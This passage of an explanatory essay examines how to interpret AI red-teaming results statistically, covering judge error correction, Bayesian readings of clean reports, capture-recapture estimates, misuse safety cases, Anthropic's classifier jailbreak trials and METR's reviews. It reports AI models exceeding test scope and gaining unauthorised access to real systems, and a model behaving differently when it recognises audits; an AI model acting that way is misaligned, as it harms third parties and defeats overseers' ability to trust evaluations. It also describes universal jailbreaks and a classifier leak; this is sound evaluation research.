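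Another part of the exercise used about 20 variations on each of 60 forbidden questions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but after checking many cases by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to its automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without seeming to discriminate. The grader credited Sonnet with resisting because it refused, but marked Opus as failing for suggesting lawful criteria that apply equally to every tenant. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so much worse that the difference remained clear despite the grading errors, as one would expect from the judge formula when a gap is large.

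The exchange offers a little evidence about search. OpenAI reports that the problems Anthropic found in OpenAI's models generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities. But Anthropic also tested areas that OpenAI had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing. One might expect this if two laboratories agree on the prominent risks and differ on the rest, but the companies did not compare lists of findings made under common rules.

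*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, has perhaps the closest design. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden, undesirable objective, then asked several teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Because the researchers had planted it, they could check each team's answer. But success at finding one planted problem does not show how much two teams' lists would overlap on a model with many unknown failures.

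The best available figures therefore come from related fields. Two randomly chosen penetration testers on the university network shared about one finding in seven, and the findings from repeat runs of AI systems searching code overlapped by 35 to 83 per cent. The findings of human teams testing a chatbot could overlap more or less than either.

### Logs, frozen versions, scoring rules and second teams

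Detailed logs are probably the easiest improvement. They should record the prompts, replies, model version, settings and judge's verdict for every attempt, including failed ones. Another judge can then rescore the same outputs, and readers can recalculate the success rate for one try or for 50. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough for this. Logs can contain working attacks or private data, so organisers may have to limit who sees them.

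Testing a frozen version of the target rules out undisclosed changes as an explanation for different results. Outputs can still vary, as Larsen's tests at zero temperature show, and the frozen version gradually becomes a poor guide to the product customers use. The bank could keep the frozen copy for comparing teams and rerun the successful attacks on the live assistant.

Shared scoring rules should help judges agree, especially if organisers settle doubtful cases before testing starts, as Seah and colleagues recommend. But judges can agree on a bad rule. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is perfectly precise and has nothing to do with safety. Organisers should also have people check a sample of verdicts for each target and type of attack. They can then estimate the judge's error rates and correct the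 result by rearranging the earlier formula:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with two equally safe systems, this turns both 46 and 60 per cent back into 50. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed, or it can't be used to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

Publishing the plan before the exercise would make it harder to choose a favourable cutoff afterwards. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that this and similar practices have improved the social and behavioural sciences to varying degrees.

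None of these measures shows whether another team would find the same failures, so at least some exercises need two independent teams. This doesn't have to double the cost, because organisers can split the same number of working days between the teams, although both teams then have to learn the system. The teams should not share notes until both have submitted their reports.

Each team should then rerun the findings that only the other team made. If a prompt that the bank's second pair missed works on nearly every try, that pair probably never tried anything like it, and the bank should look for testers with different habits. If it works on one try in twenty, the second pair may have tried it and been unlucky, which the bank could check in their logs. If they did try it, more repeats would help more than different testers.

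## What few or no findings say about safety

A confirmed finding proves that a failure exists, but a lack of findings is harder to interpret. If the bank's testers report no leaks, there may be none, the rules may have kept the testers away from a leak, or they may have looked in the right place and missed it. Their report would read the same in each case.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute measured the hacking skill of the model Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The runs prove that the model was capable of this behaviour, but they do not show how often a customer would see it, because the institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against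 hacking were off. At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31 per cent chance of never seeing the behaviour.

### How far silence lowers the probability of a failure

Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a report with no findings. Let π be the probability, before the exercise, that the target has a particular serious failure. Let s be the probability that the scope includes the failure if it exists, and d the probability that the testers find it if the scope includes it. If the testers raise no false alarms, then

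P(failure exists | no finding) = π(1 − sd) / (1 − πsd)

Suppose π is 50 per cent, s is 70 per cent and d is 60 per cent. Of 100 systems like this, 50 have the failure. The scope includes it in 35 of those, and the testers find it in 21. They report nothing on the other 79 systems, 29 of which have the failure. The probability that a system with a clean report has the failure is therefore 29/79, or about 37 per cent. Better testers or a wider scope would lower it further:

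| Chance of finding the failure if in scope | 70% chance that it is in scope | 95% chance that it is in scope |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 30% |
| 95% | 25% | 9% |
| 100% | 23% | 5% |

With the narrower scope, there is still a 23 per cent probability that the failure exists even if a perfect team finds nothing. Longer exercises, such as those of at least 12 weeks that the EU requires for some financial firms, give testers a better chance of finding failures within scope but do not help them find failures outside it.

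Repeating the exercise under the same rules is also less reassuring than it seems. If ten teams, each with a 60 per cent chance, all report nothing, the probability stays at about 23 per cent, because the same exclusion stops all of them from finding the failure. Treating their reports as independent evidence would wrongly give 0.4 per cent. A shared blind spot has the same effect, even if the written rules allow everything.

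The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. With the original scope and testers, a clean report lowers a 10 per cent probability to 6 per cent and a 90 per cent probability to 84 per cent. A customer who distrusts the bank and one who trusts it can therefore read the same report and reasonably reach very different conclusions.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. An organiser could estimate them from past exercises by checking how many of the serious failures found after release had been in scope. This would miss failures that nobody has noticed, so the estimate would probably be too favourable.

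A search can miss incidents outside its scope, as Anthropic's search of its own records did. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a quick filter that passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is much better evidence that there were no more incidents this serious, but it still depends on the filter and on Claude's judgement.

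### Estimating how many failures remain

Several statistical methods use what testers found to estimate what they missed. Ecologists developed one of them, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For testers, the formula is

total failures ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures that two testers found working separately, and m is the number that both found. The second tester found a fraction m/n₁ of the failures the first tester found, and the method assumes that the second tester found the same fraction of all failures.

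In the earlier example of a target with 20 failures, 15 of them in scope, each tester averages 3.6 findings and the two share an average of 2.04. The estimate is therefore 3.6 × 3.6 / 2.04, or about 6. This is too low because the failures both testers find are mostly obvious ones. Each tester finds 57 per cent of what the other finds, but only 24 per cent of everything in scope.

Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. Each of the bank's two pairs of testers had four findings, and the pairs shared two, which gives an estimate of eight. One shared finding would have given an estimate of 16, and three would have given about five.

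More testers make better estimates possible. A formula developed by the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of failures that exactly one tester found (f₁) and the number that exactly two found (f₂). For k testers,

failures not yet found ≈ ((k − 1)/k) × f₁² / (2f₂)

With two testers in the 20-failure example, the formula again gives a total of about 6. With ten testers, f₁ averages 4.65 and f₂ averages 2.32, so the formula predicts 4.2 unfound failures in addition to the 10.8 already found. The total of 15 matches the actual number of failures in scope. The estimate is this accurate only because the 12 obscure failures are all equally hard to find. When difficulty varies more, as it usually does, the result is better read as a minimum. It also leaves out the five failures that the rules exclude.

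The ten professionals on the university network found 49 vulnerabilities between them. At least 39 of these were found by only one tester, and at most eight by exactly two. By Chao's formula, at least 86 more remained, so the ten had found little more than a third. The estimate of 86 may be too high if the testers' habits consistently sent them to different parts of the network, since their findings would then overlap less. But it still gives clients reason to doubt that ten reports make a complete list.

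The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next finding will be new by dividing the number of failures seen exactly once by the total number of findings, counting repeats. On the university network, this gives at least 39/69, or 57 per cent, so an eleventh tester with similar skills could expect more than half of their findings to be new.

The method assumes that future testers will search as past ones did. If the bank's testers produced 500 leaks with variations on one prompt, the organisers might count these as one failure seen 500 times. No failure would then have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new finding would be zero, even though the testers had barely explored the assistant.

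All these methods need some findings. When there are none, testers can use the rule of three. If each attempt has a probability p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 attempts without a leak, for example, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that the leak rate was below 1 per cent. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, that limit still allows up to 1,000 leaks a month. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need three million clean attempts.

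The rule assumes that the attempts resemble real use and that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge misses half the leaks, the limit doubles. If the 300 attempts all use one template, they may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Testers are usually more hostile than ordinary customers, so the limit may be too high for everyday conversations. Like the estimate by Li and colleagues, the limit is a poor guide to deliberate attacks.

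Organisers can also plant failures and see how many the testers find. If testers find eight of ten planted failures and four real ones, organisers assume that they also found 80 per cent of the real ones and estimate a total of five. This estimate is accurate only if the planted failures are as hard to find as the real ones. In the 20-failure example, planted failures as easy as the obvious ones would give an estimate of 4.5 for one tester, while planted failures of average difficulty would give the correct 15. Organisers cannot easily match the difficulty of failures that nobody has found, and they may plant only the kinds that testers would also think of.

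Planting failures is more informative when testers do badly. If a team misses easy planted failures, the organisers have good reason to give no weight to its lack of other findings. Success is weaker evidence. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents the company already knew about, but a method that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would do that about one time in twenty. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, with the same set-up mistake, so the result is little evidence of how well the search would catch a different kind of incident.

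### From testers' hours to attackers' effort

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if nothing prevented it. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its method measures how long testers take to get past the safeguards, so it doesn't require the testers to fail.

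Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Each tester tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. It then plots the number of requests each tester got answered against the time spent. Testers learn when they would have been banned, but they keep their accounts during the main test because a ban would interrupt the search. The developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get round a ban, then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

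A second calculation converts this time into risk. Suppose a novice could put Q requests a day to the assistant without safeguards, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. The attacker then needs r/Q + E(r) days to get as far as they would have got in r/Q days without safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is the probability that someone who spends t days succeeds without safeguards, and p_post(t) is the same probability with them. The expected damage per year is

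risk = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

An invented example shows how much a safety estimate can depend on the testers' skill. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could get five a day from an unguarded assistant, finishing in 20 days. If the time attackers persist is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 days, 37 per cent last long enough. Evading the safeguards takes the testers an extra half day per answer, which raises the total to 70 days, and only 3 per cent of attackers would last that long. But if real attackers were twice as fast as the testers at evading the safeguards, they would need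 45 days, and 10.5 per cent would succeed. The developer would have underestimated the number of successes by a factor of three and a half.

Clymer and colleagues guard against this by requiring testers who are more competent on average than novice attackers. They propose hiring testers with proven skill at evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success, and giving them at least as much money and information as an attacker would have. A developer can check the payments and information fairly easily, but competence is harder to verify because certificates and years of experience predicted results poorly among penetration testers.

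Comparing averages may not be enough, because attackers greatly outnumber testers and can share what they learn. The biggest danger is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly any question. Suppose each of ten testers has a 2 per cent chance of finding one, while each of 5,000 attackers has a 0.1 per cent chance. Each tester is 20 times as likely as each attacker to find one, but there is only an 18 per cent chance that at least one tester does, compared with a 99 per cent chance that at least one attacker does. If that attacker publishes the method, the extra time falls to almost nothing for everyone, and 37 per cent of attackers in the earlier example would again succeed.

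The safety case deals with this by continuing the test after release. The developer would pay rewards for jailbreaks, search the internet and black markets for them, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approached the limit. In a simulation with example settings, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. This plan is good for jailbreaks that become public but weaker for one that a small group keeps to itself, because the developer would see nothing and might take that as a sign that the safeguards were working.

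The calculation is also harder when testers find nothing. If they spend 40 hours without getting an answer, the developer learns that the first answer usually takes longer than that, but not whether it takes 50 hours or 5,000. Testers who succeed slowly provide more useful data than testers who never succeed. Clymer and colleagues recognise that extending the curves is difficult, which is one reason they prefer continuous testing.

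The argument also covers only one kind of attacker and one route to harm. The claim that no other route matters relies on expert judgement. In the Bayesian example, that claim corresponds to the chance that the scope includes the failure, which better testers cannot raise. Clymer and colleagues say the method suits harms that take days or weeks of work with the assistant, and is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that making every assumption cautious would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Using testers far better than any likely attacker could have the same effect.

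### The trials of Anthropic's classifiers

When red-teamers find few or no problems, the inference that a system is safe is rarely tested soon afterwards, but it was for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These are separate models that monitor what users send and what the chatbot writes, and block dangerous material such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. The aim was to find a universal jailbreak that would get the chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions.

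No participant got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would have given. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' reports.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version. Four participants got through all eight questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

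The results are compatible. If every hour of testing had the same small chance of success, the highest plausible rate in the private trial would be about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, by the rule of three. At one per 4,000 hours, well within that limit, the private testers would have had a 31 per cent chance of finding none. The public also attacked a different target, as the prototype had refused many more requests than later versions. The outcomes could therefore differ because of the target, the larger pool of attackers or luck.

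Sharma and colleagues accurately reported that their testers had found no universal jailbreak, but one was found in the updated system within weeks. The private trial was still evidence that finding one was difficult, since skilled people with a financial incentive had spent thousands of hours trying. In a safety case, the need for that much effort is a large obstacle for a lone novice, but it offers much less protection once one successful attacker shares the method.

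One report from the private trial seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had connected the system. Users could still receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged harmful content. The researchers attributed this to the infrastructure rather than the classifiers, which is reasonable if the aim is to judge the classifiers. But an attacker could exploit the flaw either way, and Sharma and colleagues recommended testing the infrastructure as well.

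Safeguards can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own assessment, notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously missed eleven-month classifier gap. Tests run while classifiers are working give no assurance about such a gap. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place, supported mainly by the developer's procedural commitments. Regular checks that the safeguards are running would support this claim better.

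A later test shows how uncertain the number of hours can be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that participants estimated their own time when they submitted jailbreak attempts. People who tried and submitted nothing would presumably be missing from that record, although their failures are evidence too. The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5 per cent of their requests refused by the classifiers, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. This filter is practical, but it could also exclude an attacker whom the classifiers rarely caught. A safety case that uses testers' hours to estimate attackers' effort would contain the same errors.

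### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The classifiers block a known kind of misuse. Having few or no findings is harder to interpret when developers are looking for harmful tendencies in the model itself, because they may not know what form these would take. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it is pervasive if it affects the model's behaviour generally.

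Only one of Anthropic's four reasons is that its tests would probably have revealed such a problem. The others are its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the way it trained the current models. Based on each reason alone, Anthropic calls the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but its overall conclusion is "very unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are at least partly independent. If all four depend on the same belief about how misaligned models behave, combining them adds much less.

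Anthropic's report treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate problem and claims only that the expected harm from it is low. This caution makes sense because tests may entirely miss a problem that needs a particular trigger, even though they should often catch one that affects most behaviour. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

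METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

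If an assessment would probably return "low" whether the true risk was low or high, a result of "low" should barely change anyone's mind. In the Bayesian formula, d is small, so the probability after the test stays close to the probability before it. An argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem because it does not depend on having found every harmful tendency. But that argument weakens as models improve, so tests for harmful tendencies will have to provide more of the reassurance.

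The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its tests. Examples found only in that version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

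Reviewers have since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR later reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research, using extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra access contributed.

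Access for reviewers does not help if the model behaves differently during tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), examined the company's published figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The post argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

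Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much evidence of safety a clean audit provides. The audit loses nothing if the model makes the same choices in tests as in real use. But if the model hides a harmful tendency whenever it recognises a test, the lost transcripts may be the ones that would have revealed it, and running more of the same tests would not help. The problem is probably less serious for tests of safeguards against misuse. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model would need an unlikely combination of aims to behave well for testers and then help a novice cause mass harm.

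### Security theatre and imperfect evidence

Critics fear that companies and governments use red-teaming mainly to look careful. Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that provide little protection. They pointed to the US executive order on AI then in force, which mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify which failures it should catch or who should take part. They also analyzed public comments to NIST and concluded that the public discussion did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution.

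They considered red-teaming useful as a broad idea and thought companies might use it effectively in private, alongside other tests. But they objected to vague exercises with reassuring conclusions. To discourage these, they proposed that organisers state beforehand how they will judge success and how much risk they would accept.

The defence of imperfect tests is that developers have to decide about release anyway. Clymer and colleagues make this argument for their risk calculation, which they consider uncertain but more helpful than having no model. The Bayesian example supports them. Without an exercise, 50 of every 100 systems the bank released would have a serious failure. An exercise with the original scope and testers would find the failure in 21 of those 50, and if the bank repaired it each time, only 29 would still have it. The exercise would be well worth running even though a clean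 report would still leave a 37 per cent chance of failure.

Whether the clean report alone can justify release depends on how much risk the bank will accept. If the bank would release the assistant at any probability below 40 per cent that the failure exists, the report changes the decision, because it lowers that probability from 50 per cent to just under 40. If the limit is 10 per cent, even a clean report from perfect testers could not justify release under the same rules, because the probability would still be 23 per cent. The bank would then need a wider scope, or protection that does not depend on finding the failure, such as preventing the assistant from looking up balances.

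A customer or regulator could therefore ask the bank, before testing starts, which results would delay the release. If none would, testing may still find problems worth fixing, but the bank could not honestly cite a lack of findings as its reason for going ahead.
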